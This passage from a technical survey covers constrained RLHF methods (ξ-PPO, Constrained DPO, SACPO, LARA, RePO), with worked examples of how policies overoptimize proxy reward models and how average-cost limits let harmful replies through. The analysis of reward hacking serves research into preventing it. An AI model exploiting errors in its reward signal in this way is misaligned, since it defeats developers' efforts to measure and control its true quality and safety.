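$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]=\theta_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

where θ_i is the target for reward i. Without the constraints, the best policy would be the reference policy itself. With them, the policy moves only as far as it must to reach the targets.

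The solution has a familiar form. Giving each constraint a multiplier ξ_i and repeating the derivation for ordinary RLHF yields

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{i}\xi_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

With a single reward, this is the ordinary RLHF optimum with β = 1/ξ. In the four-reply example, the reference policy has a mean reward of 1.21. A target of 2.0 gives ξ = 0.5, and so the same policy as ordinary training with β = 2. A target of 2.55 gives the policy for β = 1. So with one reward, a KL penalty can also reach any ideal policy that the swap leads to. But the developer now sets the reward level, and training finds the matching β.

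A target for helpfulness does not limit harm. At a mean reward of 2.0, the harmful share in the example is 41%, about twice that of the reference policy.

### At least, exactly or at most

Moskovitz and colleagues tried four ways of using the targets and compared them with ordinary PPO.

| Method | What training optimizes | Requirement on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL divergence | None |
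| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | At least the target |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Exactly the target |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL divergence | At most the target |
| PPO-SAT | Weighted squared distance of the rewards from their targets | None beyond the objective |

The PPO baseline already had something like a Lagrange multiplier: a KL coefficient that rose when the divergence was above a set level and fell when it was below, a common practice in RLHF. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO instead adjust the weight on each reward during training.

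With "at least", a multiplier can't go below zero. Once a reward exceeds its target, its multiplier falls towards zero and training stops pushing that reward up, but nothing in the constraint pushes it back down. It may go on rising because it is correlated with another reward that still needs to increase. With "exactly", too much reward is a violation as well, so the multiplier can take either sign:

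$$\xi_i\leftarrow\xi_i+\eta\,\big(\theta_i-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]\big).$$

A long stretch above the target makes ξ_i negative, and training then favours responses that score lower on that reward.

Suppose a second reward model in the four-reply example scores detail, giving the replies 0, 1, 3 and 5 in the order of the table. The reference policy averages 0.92 for detail, and the targets are 2.0 for helpfulness and 1.4 for detail. Raising helpfulness alone to 2.0 lifts detail to about 1.67, since the more helpful replies are also more detailed. μ-PPO allows this, so the multiplier on detail is zero. ξ-PPO requires detail to come down to 1.4, which takes a weight of about +1.50 on helpfulness and −0.97 on detail. If more detail stops improving answers at 1.4, μ-PPO has overshot that point.

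All-PPO can also push a reward down, but it maximizes the same scores that its constraints limit. With PPO-SAT, the developer still has to choose the weights, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, and their formula applies the squared penalty to individual scores. One of their rewards was either 0 or 1 for each response, with a target of 0.48. The squared distance is about 0.23 for a score of 0 and 0.27 for a score of 1, so the average penalty is lower when every response scores 0 than when the scores average 0.48.

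### Finding the proxy points

The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday human conversations. The model generated the next utterance in a conversation from the previous five. One reward was METEOR, an automatic metric that compares the wording of the response with that of the human reply in the dataset. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier assigned the response the same purpose as the human reply (such as informing or asking a question) and 0 otherwise.

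Moskovitz and colleagues measured response quality with an average of six other text metrics, not human judgments. Three measured word overlap with the human reply, and three measured variety and length. The team wanted a score that would rise and then fall as training increased METEOR or intent, and they say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether the method prevents overoptimization where it is known to occur, but it provides no evidence about how common overoptimization is.

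To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time with no KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the quality score during training. Quality rose and then fell with either reward. The simplest estimate of each proxy point is the value of the reward when quality peaked.

This estimate ignores the other reward. Training on intent alone also changes METEOR, so the run covers only some of the possible pairs of scores, and the pair with the highest quality may not be among them. The team therefore pooled the measurements, fitted quality as a degree-10 polynomial in both rewards, and found the maximum of the fitted surface. They excluded regions with few measurements, where such a flexible polynomial can take absurd values. The maximum gave targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. No single run had reached this point, so it is a prediction from the fit.

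The preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also devised a search within a single training run. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which needs measured values but no gradients. For two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair in turn and measures the policy's quality when it gets there. The search then tries replacing the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the better pairs are (0.46, 0.22) and (0.48, 0.20) and the worst is (0.44, 0.18), the next candidate is (0.50, 0.24). Depending on how good the new pair is, the search goes further in that direction, tries a point closer in, or moves the other pairs towards the best one.

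Some pairs of scores are unattainable, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The team started the search near the scores of the untrained policy and allowed each pair at most an eighth of the run. They also reused earlier measurements when the search proposed a pair within 5% of one already tested.

A search run reached strong quality scores in 256,000 steps, compared with 1.28 million steps for ten preliminary runs of ordinary length. Some searches found the highest point of the fitted surface, but at least one converged to a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that only a small range of target pairs was feasible, so the starting triangle might already have included a good one.

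In the version published at ICLR in 2024, Moskovitz and colleagues added BLEU, another word-overlap metric, as a third reward. The search beat PPO with a third of the total training steps, over three random seeds. But BLEU was also one of the six metrics in the original quality score. Unless the team changed that score for this test, the models were trained on one of the metrics used to evaluate them.

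### Bounded multipliers

PPO adjusts the probability of each token according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after that token than the policy's average. Moskovitz and colleagues calculate an advantage A₀ for closeness to the reference policy and an advantage A_i for each reward, then combine them:

$$A=\Big(N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\Big)A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,A_i .$$

μ-PPO passes each multiplier through a sigmoid to get a weight w_i between 0 and 1. ξ-PPO uses tanh instead, so its weights lie between −1 and 1 and can be negative. These bounds prevent a noisy run of violations from producing a very large weight.

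They also change the weight of the KL term. With two rewards, the KL term has a weight of 1 when both reward weights are 0.5, but only 0.1 when both are 0.95. It therefore nearly disappears when the rewards are far below their targets, so an unreachable reward target removes almost all the pull towards the reference policy. In Safe RLHF, the KL term keeps its full weight.

Bounding a multiplier with tanh also makes it slow to reverse, because the curve is nearly flat at its ends. When a weight has reached 0.95, the gradient that adjusts the multiplier is about a tenth of what it would be at zero, so the weight can stay high long after the reward has reached its target. Moskovitz and colleagues found that they could reduce this delay by using little or no momentum, which carries part of each multiplier update over into the next. They set it to 0.1.

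The team also changed the multiplier updates to use the rewards that responses actually received. PPO trains a separate network to predict future reward, but its early predictions are poor, and updates based on them could treat a target as met when it wasn't.

### Results on DailyDialog

Each method ran for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest quality scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The constraints largely worked. ξ-PPO came close to both targets, and All-PPO stayed below them. μ-PPO reached both but continued past the intent target, which Moskovitz and colleagues suggest is why it scored slightly lower.

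All-PPO did worse than both. Its multipliers and rewards swung widely during training, probably because its objective conflicts with its constraints. Even under favourable conditions, the theory behind the alternating updates guarantees convergence only for the average over all iterations, so the final policy can come from any point in the oscillation. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillated, but with long stable periods.

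The results were sensitive to shifting the targets by 10%. With lower targets, quality rose faster at first because the policy met them sooner and training could then focus on keeping it close to the reference policy, but quality levelled off at a lower score. When the targets were too high, training continued to optimize reward rather than the KL objective, and overoptimization returned. This happens because, in the formula for the combined advantage, rewards that remain below target push their weights towards 1, and the weight on closeness to the reference policy then falls towards zero. Overestimating a proxy point therefore also weakens the KL term, just as the policy enters the region where the reward is unreliable.

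Targets from the fitted surface also beat targets from the separate curves, so the correlation between the two rewards mattered in practice.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, using three seeds each and the settings they had chosen for the shorter runs. ξ-PPO was more stable on average. Fixed weights that suit 128,000 steps may push a policy past its proxy points by 384,000 steps, while ξ-PPO can lower its weights once the policy reaches those points. In the 2024 version, they add that one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after roughly twice the normal training time. Its METEOR score dropped below the target and its quality fell.

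The team gave PPO ten preliminary runs to choose its reward weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But those runs varied only the weights on METEOR and intent, from 0.25 to 1, and the listed settings give a single KL target of 0.5. A search over the KL limit would have been a harder test for ξ-PPO, because developers usually control overoptimization by adjusting that limit.

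Moskovitz and colleagues conjecture that adjusting the weights during training is itself beneficial. They note that in constrained reinforcement learning, fixing the weights at their optimal values doesn't guarantee convergence to the right solution. This is a problem when several policies tie for the highest weighted reward and only a particular mixture of them meets the constraints. If the KL term has a positive weight, however, each set of weights has only one optimal policy. Any benefit from adjusting the weights must then come from the path training takes, or from negative weights, which the PPO search didn't include.

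The sample outputs reflect how small the model was. In one dialogue, a patient complains of a sore throat, a headache and weakness, and the doctor proposes an examination. ξ-PPO's continuation reasonably asks about the patient's condition and whether there is a fever, while PPO's continuation tells the patient, "You're always so busy." In another dialogue, someone has just failed to get into New York University, and ξ-PPO produces "What did you do?"

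All these methods also need some access to the true measure of quality. For a real assistant, that means pausing training to ask people. METEOR and intent are both scored from 0 to 1, but learned reward models have no fixed scale, so a proxy point found for one reward model gives no information about the proxy point for another.

### A rerun with a learned reward, 2025

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO on a larger model with a learned reward. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, which uses a large reward model as the gold standard. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 preference pairs. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, on which they trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, which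 was also the starting model for Safe RLHF, a project whose team overlaps with theirs.

To set the target, Dai, Chen and colleagues ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall in each run, and chose the most conservative of these points. They made one change to ξ-PPO, clipping the multiplier at −1 and 1 instead of using tanh. Their runs used large batches and relatively few updates, and tanh made the multiplier respond too slowly.

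ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward continued to change. Training was unstable, and response length varied unpredictably. The paper's own method reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. In a comparison using the largest proxy, it also had a higher win rate against Alpaca-7B than the other methods, including ξ-PPO.

Policies with the same average proxy reward can differ in quality. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured how quickly the proxy loses accuracy on unfamiliar text. They called a response unsupported if it contained any token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. In three runs of plain PPO, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76% of comparisons of supported responses, but on only 58 to 62% of those of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, and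 it can grow even while a policy's proxy reward stays at the target.

In theory, the KL objective should stop the drift, because only one policy reaches the target at the smallest possible divergence. The cut-off may have weakened this objective. With a single reward, the weight on the KL term is 1 minus the multiplier on the reward, so it drops to zero when the multiplier reaches 1. The policy could then make much of its progress towards the target with no KL term, and end up far from the reference policy.

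Their alternative, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), penalizes the unfamiliar text directly. The reward model also predicts how likely each token is in its training data. When that probability falls below a threshold, usually 1 in 10,000, BSPO assigns the continuation a very low value. Otherwise, it leaves the value estimate unchanged. This lets the policy move far from the reference policy in KL divergence as long as its text stays similar to the reward model's training data.

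The rerun is weaker evidence against constrained RLHF in general than it might seem. ξ-PPO was designed to balance several rewards, but this test used only one, which reduces the method to choosing β automatically. ξ-PPO was also a baseline in a paper promoting a competing method, and the paper's authors had changed how it bounded the multiplier. They left it out of a further test in which GPT-4o compared responses. There, plain PPO's Elo score rose from 1178 to 1182 after 79 steps and then fell to 1164 after 158, although its proxy reward kept rising. BSPO reached 1254. Without ξ-PPO, this test doesn't show whether a reward target would have stopped PPO near its peak, as constrained RLHF was meant to do.

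### Stopping rules in later work

ξ-PPO makes the proxy reward level off by design. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against taking a plateau in proxy reward for a plateau in true reward, and adds that quality may begin to fall while the proxy is still improving. A sound stopping rule, on this view, needs a protected source of evidence about quality. Moskovitz and colleagues had such a source in their six text metrics, but they used the same metrics to choose the targets and to judge the final policies.

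The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats bounding the reward as a separate remedy. Capping the score of each response differs from setting a target for the average. In the four-reply example, a cap of 3 would make catastrophic help score no higher than harmful help. With a target of 2.0 for the mean, catastrophic help still scores highest, and a policy can still use it to raise the average.

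The survey also describes thresholds for systems that generate many candidate responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The developer tunes the amount of search so that it stops before the selected responses start to exploit errors in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues that tunes such a setting using an independent reward signal.

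## From 2024: computing the multiplier from the KL-regularized solution

Safe RLHF and ξ-PPO both adjust their multipliers during training, which takes a lot of compute and sometimes makes training unstable. Starting in 2024, several groups instead used the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective. This solution lets a developer, in principle, calculate the multiplier λ from the frozen reference policy's responses before fine-tuning, then train once on a fixed score.

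### The exact solution and its dual

For a fixed λ, the constrained problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward, so the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the form for a single KL term with a fixed coefficient, which Safe RLHF's split penalty does not have. Substituting the policy into the Lagrangian gives a function of λ alone, called the dual function:

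$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\tau .$$

For any λ ≥ 0, no policy that meets the limit can have an objective above D(λ). The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D and the best achievable objective, and in some problems it is positive. Here the objective is concave and the mean cost is linear, so the gap is zero as long as some policy stays strictly under the limit (Slater's condition). The λ that minimizes D is therefore the right multiplier, and its policy π_λ solves the constrained problem.

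The slope of D is τ minus the mean cost of π_λ, and its second derivative is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so D is convex and the mean cost never increases as λ rises. With one constraint, a binary search is therefore enough to find the λ that minimizes D.

In the four-reply example with β = 1 and a limit of zero, the search gives λ ≈ 0.305.

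| λ | Mean cost | Mean reward | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.93 | 2.55 | 1.957 |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | 2.04 | 1.708 |
| 0.305 | 0.00 | 1.95 | 1.701 |
| 0.5 | −0.64 | 1.68 | 1.770 |
| 1 | −1.30 | 1.27 | 2.294 |

The optimal policy refuses 17% of the time, gives safe help 55% of the time, harmful help 28%, and catastrophic help 0.5%. Its mean reward is 1.95 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.25 nats. The difference, 1.70, equals the lowest value of D, as it should when there is no duality gap.

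Without the KL term, λ would be 0.25, but that value alone would not determine the right policy. Safe help and harmful help would both score 2.25, so every mixture of the two would maximize r − λc. Only a mixture of three parts safe help to one part harmful help gets the most reward within the limit. If λ were slightly lower, the best policy would always give harmful help, and if it were slightly higher, always safe help. The KL term removes these ties and makes the mean cost change smoothly with λ.

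### Training on relabelled pairs

Most of the 2024 methods avoid reinforcement learning by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO rearranges the closed form of ordinary RLHF to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Substituting this difference into the reward-model loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

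For a constrained problem, the preference pairs should reflect r − λc, but annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* introduces Constrained DPO, which scores each response in an existing dataset with a reward model and a cost model. It then samples a new label for each pair, preferring the first response with probability σ(r_λ(y₁) − r_λ(y₂)), where r_λ = r − λc. After running DPO on the new labels, it estimates the trained policy's mean cost and takes a gradient step on λ. The theory assumes that the relabelled dataset is large enough to recover r_λ exactly.

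The experiments used Llama-2-7B and a limit of zero, with five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts.

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 1.78 | +10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | +12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Constrained DPO gets much more reward than Beaver-v1 while staying within the limit. But Beaver-v1's mean cost is more than 11 points below the limit, so part of the difference comes from excess caution that a lower λ might have corrected. The run with λ = 1 is a fairer comparison, since it gains 2.5 points of reward for about 2 points of cost.

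Constrained DPO still needs a new round of fine-tuning whenever λ changes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, also pointed out that the method's update can make λ negative, which would reward the policy for harm.

### Finding λ before training

Huang and colleagues calculate λ first. They require the mean safety score (the cost with its sign reversed) to exceed that of the reference policy by a chosen margin. This requirement is equivalent to an ordinary limit on cost, but it doesn't depend on the zero point of the scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt when the scoring model is trained only on comparisons.

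Their main algorithm, MoCAN, first samples responses from the reference policy and scores them with a reward model and a safety model. It then uses these scores to estimate D and minimizes the estimate without training a language model. It can reuse the same scores for a different margin or β. After fixing λ, MoCAN relabels preference pairs and runs DPO once.

A second version, PECAN, works without separate score models. It trains one policy on helpfulness labels and another on safety labels, and uses their log-probability ratios to the reference policy as the two scores. A third round of DPO produces the final policy.

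Huang and colleagues tested the calculation on Alpaca-7B, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They set eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, calculated λ for each and trained a model with it. The trained models' safety gains came close to the predictions. This is good evidence that the ideal solution can guide the training of a 7-billion-parameter network, although they used the same safety model to calculate λ and to measure the gains.

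With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest at a given level of helpfulness among the methods Huang and colleagues compared, including Beaver-v1. PECAN did slightly worse, which they attribute to inaccurate log-probability ratios. They did not compare either method with the later Beaver models.

The theory also covers errors in the score models. If these models estimate the differences in reward and safety between reference responses to within ε on average, the losses in the objective and in the safety margin are proportional to ε. The proof assumes that the true optimal policy still meets the constraint under the estimated safety model, and a developer can't easily check this assumption.

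### One objective at a time

The exponential in the exact solution splits into two factors, exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β), so training can apply them one after the other. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called SACPO, which first trains on helpfulness with coefficient β, then makes the resulting policy the new reference policy and trains it on safety with coefficient β/λ. In the running example, the second step has a coefficient of 1/0.305, or about 3.3, and starts from the policy that was 62% harmful.

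The two steps can use different datasets and algorithms, and in theory their order makes no difference. But the factorization relies on the KL penalty and doesn't generally hold for other measures of divergence.

SACPO's theory assumes Slater's condition and gives an upper bound on λ. The bound is the optimal policy's objective minus that of a known safe policy, divided by the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit. In the example, taking the reference policy as the safe one gives (1.70 − 1.21)/0.63, or about 0.78. The bound narrows the search but does not give λ. In practice, Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ.

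They also offered P-SACPO, an approximation that takes less compute. It trains a second model with a deliberately large λ and averages its weights with those of the helpfulness model. If both policies were ideal, averaging their log-probabilities and then normalizing would give exactly the solution for an intermediate λ. Averaging the network weights worked well in their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to give that solution.

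Starting from Alpaca-7B, SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. They used separate sets because, on dangerous prompts, GPT-4 seemed to rate safe models as more helpful than people did.

Some results contradicted the theory. Using DPO for helpfulness and then Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, gave much worse results than using DPO twice. The order also sometimes affected the results, especially when β/λ was small.

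Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, likewise train a helpfulness model first and then use it in a loss on harm comparisons. The reference policy cancels from that loss, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}\right),$$

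where π_r is the helpfulness model, y_s the safer response and y_h the more harmful one. This is the same loss as SACPO's safety step with DPO. The new part is a procedure for λ. After each round of training, annotators judge several times whether sampled responses are safe, and the proportion of unsafe judgments gives an estimate of each cost. The algorithm then updates λ and trains again.

Du and colleagues prove that reward and constraint violation approach their ideal values as the number of rounds and the amount of data grow, if the preference data cover the relevant responses. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not to the policy from the last round. A version that collects new comparisons during training does not need this coverage assumption.

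Du and colleagues either fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, or started from the λ = 2 model and updated λ using one of the released Beaver cost models. The adaptive version improved on the fixed one in under an hour of additional training. Both scored below Beaver-v3 on the Safe RLHF test prompts and above it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Du and colleagues present the lower scores on the Safe RLHF prompts as a trade-off for using less memory, since their fixed version fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor and Safe RLHF does not.

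### Making the last policy converge

The guarantee for a random round reflects a general weakness of alternating updates. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this weakness with a two-player problem in which one variable is updated to increase a product and the other to decrease it. In the simplest case, the product is xy and the solution is x = y = 0. Each update moves x by αy and y by −αx, which is at a right angle to the line from the solution to the current point, so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1+α²) per step. With α = 0.1, the distance is 64% greater after 100 steps, although the average of the points along the path can still be close to the solution because the path circles it.

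The KL term alone doesn't rule out this behaviour, because the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the policy but still linear in λ. The behaviour would disappear if training fully re-optimized the policy after every small change in λ, because λ would then descend the smooth curve D, but Safe RLHF takes only a few policy steps at a time.

The optimistic method adds a prediction to each update:

1. From the current policy and λ, it computes a provisional policy and a provisional λ, using the provisional values from the previous round.
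2. It returns to the current policy and λ and updates each again, this time using the new provisional value of the other.

The policy updates contain the usual KL penalty for distance from the reference policy and a second KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the current one.

Li and colleagues prove that, when optimizing over all possible policies, the last policy and multiplier converge to the optimum. They assume bounded scores, Slater's condition, and a reference policy that gives every response at least some fixed probability. The last assumption formally holds for a model with a limited response length, but the probability of any particular long response is tiny. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and the network's limitations. Safe RLHF has no comparable guarantee for its final model.

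### Neural networks and rare responses

The exact solution can assign any probability to any response, but a neural network can produce only some of these distributions. The objective is also not concave in the network's weights. So a duality gap can reappear, and a λ that is correct for the exact solution may leave the trained model above or below the limit.

The close match between predicted and measured safety in Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that this gap can be small. In SACPO, order affects the result, which shows that training does not always reach the ideal solution. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 response by Zhang and colleagues, who repeat the calculation several times, training the network nearly to convergence for each λ before updating λ. This takes more computation, and the training for each λ still finds only an approximate optimum.

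Estimating λ from reference responses introduces another error. The calculation predicts the effect of training by reweighting the sampled responses, so it can't shift probability to a response that isn't in the sample. Huang and colleagues found that about 600 prompts were enough for λ to stabilize when margins were reasonably large, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt the estimate was too large, particularly for strict margins.

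In the running example, whether the estimate of λ is too high or too low depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose many prompts all have the same four possible replies, and a developer samples only two replies to each. For a limit of −1.5, the estimated λ is about 2.85 instead of 1.52, because many pairs contain no refusal and the calculation underestimates how much safer training can make the policy. For a limit of zero, the estimate is about 0.12 instead of 0.305, because many pairs contain no harmful reply and the calculation underestimates how far the reward pushes the policy toward harmful replies. Training with λ = 0.12 would give a mean cost of about +1.0.

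Rare responses are a problem even in large samples. A response with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from about 88% of samples of 128 responses. If its combined score is one point above every other response, training to the exact optimum with β = 0.1 would raise its probability to about 96%. If the sample missed this response, the developer would have calculated λ without seeing the response that the trained model gives most often. A larger β reduces this risk by keeping the trained policy closer to the responses in the sample.

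### LARA: the same calculation without fine-tuning

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, applies the calculation to a frozen model. The method, LARA, samples reference responses to a small set of prompts and finds λ by binary search. When a user sends a prompt, the system can use r − λc as the score for best-of-n sampling or to adjust the probability of each next token.

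The paper includes an error bound for λ, but the bound is very loose when β is small. One term contains exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest possible reward and cost and Λ is the top of the search range. With R = 4, C = 10, Λ = 1 and β = 1, this factor is about 2 × 10²⁴. The bound shows that the estimate improves with more samples, but a developer can't use it to decide how many are enough.

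The calculated λ meets the cost limit exactly only if the system samples from the tilted policy π_λ itself. The paper treats λ as a heuristic for token-level methods but as exact for best-of-n, even though best-of-n has no β and gets more selective as n grows. In the running example, a limit of +1 gives λ ≈ 0.12. Catastrophic help has the highest combined score at that λ, so best-of-n picks it whenever it is among the candidates. The mean cost is about +1.6 with four candidates and +3.9 with sixteen.

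In experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the calculated λ was close to the value at which best-of-n began to meet the limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-n had the best trade-off among the methods without fine-tuning, and Safe RLHF had the best overall. However, GPT-4o mini rated best-of-n about equally safe with λ at 0, 0.6 (the calculated value) and 2. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence that λ improves safety comes only from the Beaver scores.

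## From 2024: what an average-cost limit lets through

Even a perfectly calculated λ only makes the policy meet the limit the developer chose. In the four-reply example, the policy for λ = 0.305 meets the limit of zero, yet about 28% of its replies are harmful, compared with 20% under the reference policy. It meets the limit because the harmful replies add 0.88 to the mean cost and the harmless ones subtract the same amount.

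Costs also offset each other across prompts. Suppose 40% of prompts are dangerous, with the usual four replies, and 60% are ordinary requests whose replies all cost −2. The policy trained on reward alone then has a mean cost of about −0.43. It meets the limit with λ = 0, although 62% of its replies to dangerous prompts are harmful. Adding more ordinary prompts would further loosen the constraint on replies to dangerous ones.

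Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and show that it happens in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had a mean cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made little progress on these prompts, as complementary slackness predicts for a policy already below the limit.

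Their method and two others from 2025 address the problem in different ways, but none lets a developer limit the share of responses that are harmful or how harmful the worst responses can be.

### Penalizing only positive costs

Peng and colleagues return to the requirement that Dai and colleagues dropped, that every response should have a cost of at most zero. Write c⁺ for the larger of c and 0. Every response meets the requirement exactly when the mean of c⁺ is zero, so rectified policy optimization (RePO) uses c⁺ as the penalty:

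$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c^{+}],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c^{+}],\;\lambda_{\max}\big).$$

A safe response now contributes zero, however low its cost, so it can't offset an unsafe one. No policy can have a mean c⁺ below zero, so the weight λ never falls and Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a growing penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier. Since a language model always gives some probability to harmful text, λ would rise forever without the cap λ_max.

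In the running example with β = 1, an unlimited λ removes both harmful replies and leaves 18% refusals and 82% safe help. The objective, mean reward minus the KL penalty, drops from 1.70 under the average limit to 1.00. With λ = 1, 6.5% of replies are still harmful.

RePO also produces fewer refusals than an ordinary cost penalty at the same harmful share, an advantage that Peng and colleagues don't emphasize. The ordinary penalty favours a refusal with a cost of −2 over safe help with a cost of −1, although both are harmless. With λ = 1, it produces 37% refusals, a harmful share of 1.9% and a mean reward of 1.27. RePO reaches the same harmful share at λ ≈ 1.43, with 18% refusals and a mean reward of 1.66.

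The training algorithm departs from the formula. It sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses, trains on the safe ones using reward alone, and trains on the unsafe ones using a combination of reward and cost divided by 1+λ. The cost signal measures a response's cost relative to a second network's prediction. An unsafe response that is less harmful than predicted can therefore become more likely, while a safe response to the same prompt is not rewarded for being safe.

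As in Safe RLHF, the KL penalty enters both reward and cost, here with β = 0.05. But Peng and colleagues multiplied the reward signal by 0.1 for Alpaca-7B and left the cost signal unscaled. Over their range of λ, from 1 to 15, the KL penalty is therefore about 5 to 9 times as strong on unsafe responses as on safe ones, so it pulls hardest towards the reference policy on the responses that training is meant to remove.

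The team trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, using the first-round Beaver reward and cost models. The same cost model scored the test responses. GPT-4o also judged safety, mostly on separate sets of malicious, hateful, controversial and physically dangerous requests.

| Model and method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
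| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | +6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | – | +7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

With Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B, the mean cost is almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model classifies 23% of responses as unsafe, because low-cost responses offset the unsafe ones in the average.

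RePO does better on every measure in the table, and GPT-4o's ratings make it unlikely that the policy merely exploited the cost model. Peng and colleagues present the comparison as a test of switching from c to c⁺, but the runs also differed in other ways. On Llama-3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and its reward signal was scaled down to a twentieth. Safe RLHF's λ could also fall once the policy became safer, while RePO's could not. Running Safe RLHF with a much stricter limit would have shown how much of the gain came simply from more pressure against harm.

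RePO's penalty is still an average. A mean c⁺ of 0.3 could come from 30% of responses with a c⁺ of 1 or from 3% with a c⁺ of 10, and the method treats both cases the same.

### A pessimistic limit and a held-out test

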